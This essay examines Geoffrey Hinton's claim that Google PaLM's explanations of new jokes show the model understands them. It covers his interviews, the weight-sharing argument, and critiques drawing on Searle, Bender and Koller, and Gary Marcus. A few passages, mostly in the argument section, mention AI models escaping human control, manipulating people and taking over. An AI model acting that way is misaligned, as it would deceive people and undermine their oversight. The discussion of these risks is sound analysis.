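# Geoffrey Hinton, Google's PaLM and the claim that explaining a joke shows understanding

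## What PaLM did with jokes

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model that could explain why a newly written joke was funny. The following year Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, said that this had shocked him and was one of the reasons he had come to fear AI. His reaction rests on the still disputed claim that a machine able to explain a joke that is new to it must, in some real sense, understand the joke.

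Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist, born in London in 1947, who has worked at the University of Toronto and at Google. He did as much as anyone to develop neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2018, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work on these networks. PaLM is a neural network, so Hinton was reacting to a system that built on his own work.

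### The model and the prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (2022) describes training as a few billion rounds of guessing a hidden word, comparing the guess with the real word and improving. The trained model writes by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again from the longer text, as InfoQ's *Google Trains 540 Billion Parameter AI Language Model PaLM* (2022) explains in its account of PaLM. Its answer to a question is a continuation of the text that the question began, and nothing in this procedure is specific to jokes.

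PaLM stands for Pathways Language Model, after Pathways, the system Google built to spread the training of one model over thousands of chips. Two Google engineers, Narang and Chowdhery (2022), announced it on 4 April 2022 in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. It had 540 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had set the standard two years earlier. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens (words or parts of words), according to Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022). The text came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code, and about a fifth of it was in languages other than English. Google had announced a larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, the year before, according to Tech Brew's *Google debuts a 540 billion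 parameter language model* (2022).

For the jokes, Google used a two-shot prompt. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue, and "two-shot" means that it contains two worked examples of the task before the actual case. The examples show what kind of answer should follow, much like solved problems at the top of a worksheet. They don't change the model's parameters, so this is not further training. Researchers call a prompt with a handful of such examples "few-shot".

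### The jokes and PaLM's answers

PaLM's prompt began with two jokes, each followed by an explanation. One was the old joke about borrowing money from a pessimist, who won't expect to get it back, with an explanation that most lenders do expect repayment. The prompt ended with a new joke that had no explanation, and PaLM continued the text by explaining the new joke.

The researchers wrote the test jokes themselves, with good reason. PaLM's training text included a great deal of the web, where some jokes appear with explanations attached, and one Reddit account posted little except such explanations. If PaLM had explained a well-known joke correctly, it might have been reproducing somebody's comment. The Next Web's *AI sucks at telling jokes* (2022) quoted the team's statement that "all evaluated jokes were written by the authors" and its concession that "these jokes do share abstract premises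 with existing jokes". The premises the team listed included wordplay, humorous analogies and the reversal of expectations.

That concession matters a lot. Fresh jokes rule out the simplest account of PaLM's success, which is copying, but a model that has read thousands of explained puns may still have picked up a general recipe for explaining them (find the word with two meanings, state both, say that the joke mixes them up). Before asking whether following such a recipe on new material is a rival to understanding or a part of it, it helps to look at how well a recipe could explain particular jokes.

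The best-known case is the whale joke, which Google put in its announcement. The SuperDataScience podcast episode *PaLM* includes a full reading of it. In the joke, Google has just hired an eloquent whale for its TPU team, and the whale showed the team how to communicate "between two different pods". TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips, and a pod is a large cluster of them. PaLM's answer identified TPUs as chips that Google uses for deep learning and gave both meanings of "pod". It concluded that the whale can really communicate between groups of whales, while the speaker pretends that it can do so between groups of chips.

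In a second joke, the difference between a zebra and an umbrella is that one is a striped animal related to horses and the other is a device for keeping the rain off. Infobae, an Argentine news site, published it with PaLM's reply that it was an "anti-joke" whose humour comes from giving an obvious answer when the listener expects a funny one.

Here is what a correct explanation of each joke has to identify, and whether PaLM's answer contained it:

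| Joke | What the explanation has to identify | In PaLM's answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whale | A pod is a group of whales | Yes |
| Whale | A pod is also a cluster of Google's chips | Yes |
| Whale | The joke passes off skill with whale pods as skill with chip pods | Yes, a little stiffly |
| Zebra | The question has the form of a riddle, so the listener expects a clever answer | The expectation, but not the riddle form |
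| Zebra | The answer is true, literal and dull | Yes |
| Zebra | The letdown is itself the joke | Yes |

The whale answer is the more impressive of the two because PaLM had to connect a technical term with a fact about animals, and the joke doesn't state either meaning of "pod". PaLM's answer did leave out a part of the joke that most human readers would also miss. Google had trained PaLM across two TPU pods at once, which Narang and Chowdhery presented as a technical advance, so the joke is also a small boast by the people who wrote it.

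PaLM's explanation of the zebra joke is correct, but it contains nothing about zebras or umbrellas and would be equally correct for any anti-joke. To produce it, a model has to recognise that the riddle's answer is flat and then give the standard account of why flat answers can be funny. That takes some ability, since a cruder system might have looked for a pun on "stripes". But it is much closer to what a fixed procedure could produce than an explanation specific to the joke would be.

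PaLM did less well on a third example. InfoQ reproduced a joke whose teller restarts a neural network 10,000 times from random starting points, is accused of overfitting, and concludes that "no good seed goes unpunished". The seed is the number that fixes the random starting point. Someone who tries 10,000 seeds and keeps the best result may be accused of getting it by luck, so the good seed is punished like the good deed in the proverb "no good deed goes unpunished". PaLM's answer called the joke a pun, defined a neural network and a seed correctly, and quoted the proverb. But it also said a good seed produces "a good random number generator", which is wrong because the seed only starts the generator. It never said that "seed" stands in for "deed" or mentioned overfitting, the accusation that serves as the punishment, so the reader has most of the pieces but must work out how they fit together.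 InfoQ printed the answer without mentioning these problems.

### How new the ability was

*Using GPT-3 to Explain Jokes* (2020), a blog post, tried nearly the same method two years before PaLM. The prompt gave GPT-3 two short jokes with one-line explanations as examples, including "Where did Noah keep the bees? In the ark-hives." GPT-3 explained one joke well. In that joke, the speaker picks Gandhi as a dinner guest because that leaves more food, and GPT-3 answered that Gandhi was known for his hunger strikes.

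GPT-3 mostly fell short by producing a relevant fact and stopping before it explained the joke. Given a joke that calls two actors from the Tolkien films "the Tolkien white guys" of *Black Panther*, it listed the parts they had played and did not mention that "Tolkien" sounds like "token". Given a long, filthy joke about a honeymoon in Australia, it answered that "G'day" is a greeting there. PaLM's answer about the whale explains the joke fully, while its answer about the seed has some of the same fault as GPT-3's. The comparison is loose, because the jokes and worked examples differed and nobody scored either set of answers. Still, it suggests that PaLM's advance was in the quality of the explanations, and that the task was already familiar.

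### Selected examples and scored tests

Google's announcement also included a different kind of result, scores on fixed sets of questions with known answers, which count failures as well as successes. PaLM beat the few-shot results of earlier large models on 28 of 29 widely used English-language tasks, including question answering, sentence completion and reading comprehension. On GSM8K, a collection of thousands of grade-school math problems, it solved 58% when the prompt included eight worked solutions. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on 7,500 problems and used an external calculator. Narang and Chowdhery gave 60% as the average for children aged 9 to 12.

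There is no such figure for the joke explanations. Joke explanation was not among the 29 tasks, though a hurried reader of AIwire's *Google’s Massive New Language Model Can Explain Jokes* might have thought it was, because the article mentioned the jokes in its headline and the 28 out of 29 further down. In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) scored machine explanations of cartoon captions against human ones, and they described the PaLM work as "a qualitative exploration" of joke explanations. That description seems right, since Google showed examples and left readers to judge whether they were any good.

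One clear success is enough to show that a language model *can* explain a joke it has not seen before, and the whale answer is far too specific to be luck. But the examples do not show how often PaLM failed, what kinds of joke it could not explain, or how its explanations would have compared with a person's in a blind test. Outsiders could not easily find out, since Google did not offer PaLM as a product. Marche (2022) interviewed the engineers for *The Atlantic* and told readers in *Google's AI Is Something Even Stranger Than Conscious* that he had not seen the model in action.

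Specialists were still impressed. The language researcher Sebastian Ruder, in his newsletter issue *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP*, called PaLM "exceptionally good at explaining jokes" and said he would not have expected this from current models. He had thought even detecting sarcasm and irony was far out of reach. But he also called the examples "anecdotal evidence" and concluded that the field might need more sophisticated and robust tests.

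### From "explains" to "understands"

Google's announcement stated that PaLM could provide "high quality explanations for novel jokes not found on the web". The preceding sentence classed such explanations among tasks that require "deep language understanding". Readers could infer from these two statements that PaLM understood humour, though Google did not write that it did.

Within days, many news outlets drew the disputed inference that PaLM understood the jokes it explained. Infobae stated it most directly, writing that by explaining a joke the system "shows that it understands the joke". ZME Science's *Google made an annoying AI* called the model clever enough to understand a joke, and saw a huge step towards algorithms that could understand human language "and perhaps human nature itself". The Next Web printed the team's concession about familiar premises, then called the result "another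 step toward human-level intelligence" and added that artificial general intelligence might arrive sooner than expected if PaLM also learned to write jokes.

In May, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2022), told the company's developer conference that PaLM showed breakthrough performance on tasks such as writing code, solving word problems "or even explaining a joke". Khan went further in the CNET article *Google’s AI Is Smart Enough to Understand Your Humor*, reporting that Google's AI "can now understand jokes". Khan also wrote that Google had leapfrogged *Star Trek*, whose android Data never quite grasped humour. When the technology forum Slashdot reposted the article, several readers objected that giving a reasonable answer when asked to explain a joke is not the same as getting it.

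Some coverage was more careful. The Decoder's *Google PaLM* referred to "simple jokes", and The Economist said only that PaLM could, "remarkably, explain jokes". The host of the SuperDataScience episode began to marvel that PaLM was "able to understand the intention behind these jokes", then corrected himself on air, replacing "understand" with "explain".

People at Google were also wary of the word "understanding", at least when a reporter pressed them on it. Chowdhery, who co-led the PaLM team, told Marche, "We are simply predicting language." In May 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, then a vice president of research at the company, wrote that "our systems still don’t understand language the way people do". His post, *Understanding the world through language*, praised PaLM's gains in logic and did not mention jokes. He told Marche that PaLM and similar models could be said to understand only in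 the narrow way that "a calculator understands addition".

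## What Hinton said, and how much weight he gave it

Hinton has told the story of PaLM and the jokes in public at least four times: twice in the days after news broke that he was leaving Google, once later in 2023 and once in 2026. Unlike the Google engineers, he readily said that the model understood. The versions differ in their details. Together with his other interviews from those years, they suggest that the jokes persuaded him that language models understand, and that other considerations made him afraid of what he had come to believe.

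### The four remarks

Lazarus (2023) interviewed Hinton for *The Spectator* minutes after the New York Times announced his departure from Google. In *The godfather of AI*, published in the issue of 6 May, Hinton said he had always more or less ignored the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but now saw a significant chance of it. Asked what had changed, he named PaLM, which could explain why a joke was funny. "That shocked me," he said. He had concluded that "this might just be a much better form of intelligence", and that if it was, it would replace us.

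This argument is missing a step. People can explain jokes too, so a machine that does so has at most caught up with us, which doesn't suggest a better form of intelligence. Either Hinton skipped the step or Lazarus cut it for print. The missing step probably appears later in the same article, where Hinton says that digital systems can pass on what they learn instantly and process far more data than a person can.

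Three days later, he gave a fuller answer on the American programme *Amanpour and Company*. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he says "several ingredients" changed his mind, and he names PaLM first. He had been using jokes as a "litmus test" of whether these systems really understood, and PaLM's success left him "slightly shocked". The other two ingredients were how much the models know for their size and how quickly they can share that knowledge.

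Hinton made the third remark on 4 October 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Simulcast* (2023). He was on stage in Toronto with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and the moderator asked what he had thought when ChatGPT came out. In the machine transcript, Coconote's *Insights from Radical AI Founders Event*, Hinton replies that PaLM had impressed him more, because he had always taken the ability to explain why a joke is funny as the sign that a model "really gets it". PaLM could do that, he said: "Not for every joke, but for a lot of jokes."

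This is the most careful of the four remarks, and the only one in which he mentions failures. He also said that the models were still terrible at telling jokes. A model explaining a joke is given the whole joke, but a model telling one writes a word at a time and reaches the punchline without having planned it.

The fourth came in June 2026 on the Big Technology Podcast. The host's write-up, Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, focuses on Hinton's claim that AI is already conscious and doesn't mention the jokes. But in a transcribed excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*, he says that "a combination of two things" made him realise the danger. The first was seeing chatbots, particularly Google's, that "could understand why a joke was funny", which "had always been a criterion for me". A second transcript, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI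 safety*, comes from a clip that the show released separately and has the same wording.

His wording had shifted by then. In 2023 he said that PaLM could *explain* jokes, and he treated this as evidence that it understood them. In 2026 he said that the chatbots could *understand* why a joke was funny, so he was now stating directly what he had earlier inferred. "Not for every joke" had also become "very good". People talk loosely on podcasts, so the change may mean little, but someone who heard only the 2026 version wouldn't notice that there was an inference to question.

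How long he had held the test is harder to establish. PaLM's success is better evidence if he chose the test in advance than if he saw an impressive result and then decided to call it a test. But the earliest of the four remarks came thirteen months after Google announced PaLM, so "always" rests on his memory. He had a good opening to mention the test on GV's podcast *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), released eight days after the announcement. One of the hosts asked what was still missing from true artificial intelligence, and Hinton talked about short-term memory in neural networks and didn't bring up jokes. This is weak evidence against "always", since nobody asked him directly how he would recognise understanding.

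### The other two reasons

Hinton's second point on the Amanpour programme was about storage. A network holds what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, and he put the number of connections at about a trillion for systems like ChatGPT and about 100 trillion for the human brain. Yet he thought the models had thousands of times more basic common-sense knowledge than any person, which works out to hundreds of thousands of times more per connection. He took this as a strong sign that the models have a better way than the brain of getting information into their connections.

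These figures are very rough. Common-sense knowledge has no agreed unit, and much of the brain is used for seeing, moving and running a body, none of which ChatGPT has to do. But even if Hinton overstated the ratio a thousandfold, the models would still hold hundreds of times more knowledge per connection than the brain.

Hinton had already made the same comparison of a trillion connections with 100 trillion in a July 2021 talk, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Khipu 2021 Event Series in AI* (2021). He said that backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, was much better than the brain at squeezing information into few connections. This didn't trouble him then, because he thought the brain had a different strength, learning from very little data.

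By October 2023 he had given up that defence of the brain. He told the Toronto audience that the usual comparison had been unfair because it set an MIT undergraduate against a network that started out knowing nothing. He said that a network that has already learned a great deal can pick up a new task from a few examples, and that it then compares quite well with people. PaLM's joke explanations fit this description, since the prompt contained only two worked examples.

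The third ingredient was weight sharing ("weights" is the technical name for connection strengths). In this method, 10,000 copies of a model run on 10,000 computers, all starting with the same connection strengths. Each copy processes different text and calculates how to adjust each of its connections to learn from it. The copies exchange these adjustments, and each applies the average. They are then identical again, and each has benefited from all of the text after processing only a small part of it. In Toronto, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who each read a different book and all end up knowing what is in every one. Training PaLM across two pods of chips, which Google's whale joke refers to, relies on exchanges of this kind.

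People can't share weights this way, because no two brains have the same wiring and a connection strength copied from one brain would be useless in another. We have to use sentences, and the listener works out how to change their own brain so that they might have said the same thing. Hinton estimated that a sentence carries a few hundred bits of information. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, from the 2026 podcast, he says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits. On the Amanpour programme he put the rates at trillions of bits a second for the machines and hundreds for people, a ratio of roughly ten billion to one. The 2026 explanation comes about two minutes after the remark about jokes, so weight sharing is presumably the second of his "two things".

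Explaining a joke might show that a model understands as we do. Weight sharing adds what the *Spectator* answer lacked, a reason to expect that the model could go on to learn far more than we can. This argument doesn't depend on the jokes. Hinton spoke at the EmTech Digital conference two days after the New York Times article about his departure. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports that he relied on the models' knowledge, their smaller number of connections and their ability to share, but mentions no joke.

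### When he changed his mind

Hinton showed little sign of alarm in 2022, which suggests that PaLM's joke explanations were not enough to alarm him. In the April 2022 podcast he was already describing "immortal" computers, whose connection strengths can move to new hardware when the old hardware dies, and he thought this was great for banking. He spent longer on the cheap "mortal" kind, which would learn to work with its own irregular circuits and whose knowledge would be lost when it broke. One use he had in mind was a toaster you could talk to. When a host asked what he most hoped would happen in AI in his lifetime, he said it had already happened.

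The best evidence is an interview from January 2023, when PaLM was nine months old and Hinton still worked at Google. The American radio programme *On the Media* rebroadcast it after he left, and the transcript is in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. Hinton already believed that language models understood, and his example came from ChatGPT. Asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, ChatGPT had written that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights "by their manufacturer". The Declaration says "by their Creator", so ChatGPT had to find a counterpart for socks to what God is for people. Hinton called this understanding by analogy, and said it was much more like human thought than older, rule-based AI was.

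In the same interview he described 10,000 copies of a network sharing their connection strengths, and he agreed with the host, Brooke Gladstone, that it was as if computers were telepathic. So by January he believed that the models understood, he knew about weight sharing, and he had known the figures on connections since at least 2021. But he said nothing about machines taking control. When Gladstone asked which uses of AI concerned him, he named autonomous weapons. When she asked about subtler concerns, he talked mostly about the benefits, including protein structures and better weather forecasts. When she raised the singularity, the idea that AI might transform what it means to be human, he thought that "some kind of symbiosis" was quite likely.

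There are reasons not to read too much into this silence. Gladstone's first question was about *uses* of AI, so it was natural to answer by talking about the people using it. Hinton also worked for Google at the time, and he told Lazarus a few months later that "there's inevitable self-censorship" when you work for an organisation. His choice of the sock doesn't show that PaLM had failed to impress him either, since he remarked that there were probably better examples from the big Google models, but that ChatGPT was better publicised. He may well have been thinking of the jokes.

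Hinton's own account of when he changed his mind, though, supports the same conclusion as the January interview. On the Amanpour programme in May he said he had become convinced only "a couple months ago", which would be around March 2023, that the brain's learning algorithm was not as good as the machines'. He told Lazarus that for 49 of the 50 years he had worked on the problem, he had thought brains were better. In Toronto he introduced weight sharing as something he "didn't realize until very late", and said it had made him much more interested in AI's effects on society.

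That last statement can't be literally true of weight sharing, since he had explained it on the radio in January. More likely, he realized only later that weight sharing might already make the machines he had built to imitate the brain better at learning than the brain. PaLM's jokes were part of the background to that thought. But for some months before he warned the public, perhaps most of a year, he seems to have believed that language models understood.

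Hinton didn't give the jokes as a reason for leaving Google either. He told Lazarus that he was 75 and finding technical work harder, that he wanted to praise Google's conduct and be believed, and that he wanted to speak freely. In Toronto he played down his wish to speak freely and said he had been "old and tired" and wanted to watch Netflix.

### How others retold it

Some retellings have given the joke more credit than Hinton did, because it makes a better story than weight sharing, in which machines average their connection strengths. The clearest case is Information Age's article about the Toronto event, *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. Hinton did say something like this, but about weight sharing. He had just explained how much more information the machines can exchange than we can, and Li remarked that this seemed to be the moment that had made him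 feel so negative. "That's the moment I thought we're history, yeah," Hinton answered. He had talked about PaLM's jokes several minutes earlier. Only the article's headline and opening sentences attach the line to the joke; its later text correctly places the line after the passage on sharing.

In *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, published in *Fortune* just after the Nobel announcement, Confino (2024) wrote that "the impetus" for Hinton's alarm was asking a chatbot to explain a joke he had made up. "Impetus" is too strong, given the chronology. Confino credits *Wired* for the more interesting claim that Hinton made up the joke. If that is right, Hinton took the same precaution against copying as Google's researchers.

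The Amanpour interview doesn't clearly confirm that the jokes were Hinton's own. In the published transcript, he says that he "used" PaLM and that "it could explain my jokes were funny", but the sentence is garbled, and "my" is probably a mishearing of "why". The closed captions, which PBS carries with the video, have "it couldn't explain why jokes were funny". "Couldn't" must be wrong, because two sentences later he is shocked that it could. Both versions make sense if he said that PaLM could explain why jokes were funny, in which case he didn't claim that the jokes were his.

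Both versions include the word "used", so he probably tried PaLM himself, and as a vice president at Google he was well placed to. In the other three remarks he talks only about what the models could do. He doesn't quote a joke in any of the four remarks, or say how many he tried or what PaLM answered. Readers therefore can't check the explanations that shocked him line by line, as they can with PaLM's explanation of the whale joke.

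## Does explaining a joke require understanding it?

Hinton has never set out his argument from jokes in full. He says that he used jokes as a test, that PaLM passed it, and that passing takes understanding. With the missing steps put in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. PaLM explained jokes that it had not seen before.
2. To explain a new joke, a system has to grasp the senses of its words, the background facts and what a listener would expect.
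3. Whatever grasps all of this understands the joke.
4. So PaLM understood the jokes that it explained.

Hinton came closest to stating the second premise on the 2026 podcast. In CEOInterviews' transcript he says that to see why a joke is funny, "you have to understand quite a lot".

None of this yet shows that AI is dangerous. Hinton's fear that a better form of intelligence may replace us also assumes that machines will come to understand much more than we do (weight sharing is relevant here), that they will seek control, and that we won't be able to stop them. Hinton is less sure of these assumptions. When an interviewer on the American programme *60 Minutes* asked why AI would want to take over, he replied, "I'm not saying it will happen," according to CBS News' *“Godfather of Artificial Intelligence” Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023).

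People can also accept Hinton's claim that the models understand without accepting his warning that they might take over, or the reverse. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for three decades, published the *60 Minutes* interview with his objections written in. *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, by the education researcher Stephen Downes, adds replies to Marcus. Downes mostly sides with Hinton on understanding but doesn't expect a takeover. Marcus doubts that the models understand what they write, but he won't rule out a takeover. He thinks machines might escape our control precisely because they don't know what they are doing, and that a model could manipulate people by repeating Machiavelli without understanding him.

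### What Hinton means by understanding

Early AI researchers mostly thought that understanding a sentence meant translating it into a tidy inner language and applying rules of logic to the result. PaLM has no such inner language. If they were right, PaLM does not understand the jokes it explains.

Hinton has a different theory. He holds that the meaning of a word is a large set of active features. In an interview with Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he lists some for "cat": animate, hairy, about the size of a breadbox, possibly domestic. "Dog" shares most of them. A neural network represents each word by a feature vector, a long list of numbers that records how strongly each feature applies, so similar things get similar lists. (A real network finds its own features, and most of them have no neat English name.)

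His favourite illustration is a choice between two absurd claims: either all cats are female and all dogs are male, or the other way round. Hinton says that most men in our culture immediately find the first more natural, though he told Mounk that it is less obvious to women. Logic can't explain the preference. Hinton's explanation is that the pattern for "cat" in our heads is more like the pattern for "woman" than the pattern for "man". On the Amanpour programme, according to PBS' transcript, he called the big language models "models of human intuition".

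The example shows how a network could make such a judgement without any rules. But here the network has learned a cultural prejudice, not a fact about animals, and a critic could call this association without understanding. Hinton would presumably answer that much of human understanding is the same. He has a point about jokes, since many of them depend on shared associations that nobody would defend.

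The theory goes back to a tiny language model that Hinton built in 1985 and lectured on in June 2025. According to the abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he wanted to unite the feature theory of meaning with the theory that a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words in sentences. His model turned each word into features, let the features interact to predict the features of the next word, and used its errors to improve both steps. It stored no sentences, yet it could correctly complete some it had never seen. Hinton regards today's models as its descendants and as the best account we have of how people understand language.

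The theory gives a natural account of puns. "Pod" would start with some features of an animal group and some of a computer cluster, and the surrounding words would strengthen one set or the other. In Google's whale joke, they strengthen both. PaLM could have processed the pun this way, but Hinton's remarks about the jokes include no measurement from inside PaLM to show that it did.

Hinton also bases his claim on the training task. Critics often object that a language model only predicts the next word. Hinton told Mounk that this is true, but that what prediction requires depends on how well you want to do it. A table of common phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and", but he argues that predicting as well as possible requires understanding what the writer is saying. If the text so far is a question and the next word begins the answer, a system that doesn't understand the question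 will predict that word badly, so he says training "forces" it to understand.

Hinton demonstrated this on *60 Minutes* with a riddle of his own. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room white in two years. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. It added that repainting the yellow ones would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off, which Hinton said hadn't occurred to him.

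Hinton's argument from prediction applies to the best possible prediction, but no actual model predicts that well. Marcus objects that with a big enough database you could do a "half decent job" by looking up the most similar sentence and copying what came next. With enough Ancient Greek in the database, he says, he could do the same without knowing the language. He grants that language models don't simply look things up, but argues that decent prediction doesn't prove understanding, and logically he is right. The jokes help Hinton here. Nobody had told the whale joke before, so no database contained its explanation, and the most similar sentence would have been about something else.

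By 2026 Hinton was putting it more bluntly. In a clip from the Big Technology podcast that CEOInterviews transcribed, he says, "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question." Taken literally this is too strong, because a pocket calculator answers questions about multiplication without understanding them. But just before that he describes a system that you can ask *any* question. The claim is much harder to dismiss for such a system, because a trick that answers every question is harder to imagine than one that answers a narrow range of them.

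### Patterns in the training text

Few critics have answered the joke claim directly. Some Slashdot readers did in 2022, objecting that explaining a joke isn't the same as getting it. The best-known arguments against machine understanding are older than PaLM, and Marcus's two long replies to Hinton are about understanding in general, not the joke example. Most of the objections therefore need some adapting before they apply to the joke claim.

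The argument's first premise is the easiest to check. The jokes were new, but The Next Web quoted the team's admission that the jokes' premises weren't, so PaLM may have been filling in a general template.

Marcus calls this sort of thing pastiche, which he describes as "glorified cut and paste". Hinton has replied that the models can't be pasting text together, because they store connection strengths, not text. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, Marcus answers that he meant pastiche as an analogy, and that connection strengths can reproduce text anyway. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* produced a hundred examples of ChatGPT continuing a short prompt with long stretches of the newspaper's articles. Hinton's objection therefore fails, but a model that can recite a published article may do something quite different with an unpublished joke.

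Someone can follow a recipe for explaining jokes and still understand them, though. The recipe for puns requires knowing both meanings of the word that the joke depends on. It organises the knowledge listed in the second premise rather than replacing it. People who explain puns presumably use something similar. The objection is stronger against PaLM's stock answer to the zebra joke than against its explanation of the whale joke.

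A model may be relying on memorisation when it explains a familiar joke. Popular Science's *ChatGPT is, scientifically speaking, not funny* reported signs of this when testers altered the joke about the chicken crossing the road. But the forum essay *Against LLM reductionism* cites evidence that language models can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world similar to ours, which would be surprising in a system that only memorised.

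### The Chinese room

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, observe that when scholars asked what understanding is, they nearly always had humans or other animals in mind. If a person explains a joke that is new to them, we conclude that they understood it, because we know of no other way a person could explain it. But a machine that has processed hundreds of billions of words might be able to explain the joke without understanding it.

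In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle described how someone could answer questions without understanding them. He imagined himself alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand language merely by running a program, since it too only manipulates symbols according to their form.

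Searle's argument was aimed at programs that answered questions about what a story left unsaid, such as whether a man ate his hamburger if it came burnt and he stormed out of the restaurant without paying. Explaining a joke calls for the same kind of inference. PaLM fits Searle's room quite well, because someone who knew no English could, with unlimited patience, do all of its arithmetic by hand, hundreds of billions of multiplications for every word, and end up with the explanation of the whale joke. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, cites Searle's argument as the reason some people think a language model can pass for human in conversation without being intelligent.

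The usual reply to Searle is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the question is whether the whole system understands. Likewise, Hinton understands jokes although no single neuron in his brain does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, making him the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese meant. His opponents deny that this changes anything, and the dispute has gone unresolved for decades.

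In the case of the joke, the disagreement depends on the meaning of "grasp", which appears in the second and third premises. If it means handling the meanings correctly, then PaLM did have to grasp them, but Searle will deny that this amounts to understanding and reject the third premise. If it means understanding in the full sense, the third premise is trivially true, but Searle will reject the second, because the man in the room explains things perfectly well without understanding them. The argument works only if a single meaning of "grasp" makes both premises true. Hinton thinks one does, because he believes that human understanding is just features interacting in the right way.

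Philosophers call the general form of this view functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces recent announcements of human-level AI to the same assumption, which has influenced the field since Alan Turing.

In a 2026 paper (abstract in Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism*), Adrian de Wynter built and trained a simple neural network inside the video game *Age of Empires II* and argued that, in principle, a sufficiently powerful system made of Lego could show the same supposedly human attributes as a language model. A functionalist can accept this and say that the Lego system would understand. De Wynter claims only that nobody should attribute understanding to language models without explicit criteria for measuring it, not that they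 lack it. Hinton's joke test was at least an attempt at a criterion, though he never said how many jokes a model had to explain or how well.

If Searle is right, no test of what a machine writes could show that it understands, whether the test is explaining a joke or something harder.

### Meaning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more narrowly that a system which learns only from the form of language, such as the words on a page, cannot learn what the words mean. Meaning, they said, links words to things in the world and to what speakers intend.

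Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it becomes so good at predicting the messages that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It can manage small talk, but when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

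The following year Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a language model that strings words together based on probability, without reference to meaning. Both papers came out before PaLM, so neither discusses its joke explanations.

Hinton's answer to the parrot critics is weaker than it could be. He told Mounk that they are typically linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky, who was hostile to statistics, and that they picture a language model as a table of phrases like "fish and chips". Calling them linguists is odd, because the parrot paper's authors included AI researchers such as Gebru. More importantly, his answer misses the main point, which is that Bender and Koller's octopus would never have encountered a bear, however sophisticated a predictor it was.

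The two theories of meaning that he discussed in Bristol provide a better answer. If a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words, then text contains much of that meaning. Jokes based on wordplay seem to support this. Most people who read the whale joke have never seen one of Google's TPU pods, so they know half of the pun only through words, but they can follow the joke once someone tells them in a sentence what a pod is.

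Bender and Koller could reply that these readers have seen computers, or at least machines, and can attach the new term to something they have experienced. PaLM had no experience to attach it to. I don't think the joke example can settle this, because a pun is about words and may depend on the world less than any other kind of joke. A slapstick joke about a ladder would be a harder test of Hinton's view.

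### Whether readers supply the understanding

Fluent writing may also lead people to credit a machine with more understanding than it has. The technology newsletter Disconnect accuses Hinton of falling for the ELIZA effect, named after a simple chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built in the mid-1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA did not understand what people typed, but Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

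ELIZA would have failed Hinton's test at once, though, because explaining the whale joke requires two specific facts, and ELIZA never had to supply any. A test with definite right answers is a sensible precaution against the ELIZA effect if someone checks the answers, but people don't always do so. InfoQ let PaLM's muddled account of the "good seed" joke pass, perhaps because a reader who already gets the joke fills in the rest without noticing.

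Marcus makes a related complaint that *60 Minutes* showed GPT-4 solving the paint riddle but showed none of the cases where such models fail. He lists several. One chatbot said Liz Cheney had become Speaker of the House, and another told him he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. A model could learn that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Pfeiffer but be unable to work out who Mary Pfeiffer's son is. Marcus found the last failure embarrassing because Hinton had worked on getting networks to infer family relationships almost forty years earlier.

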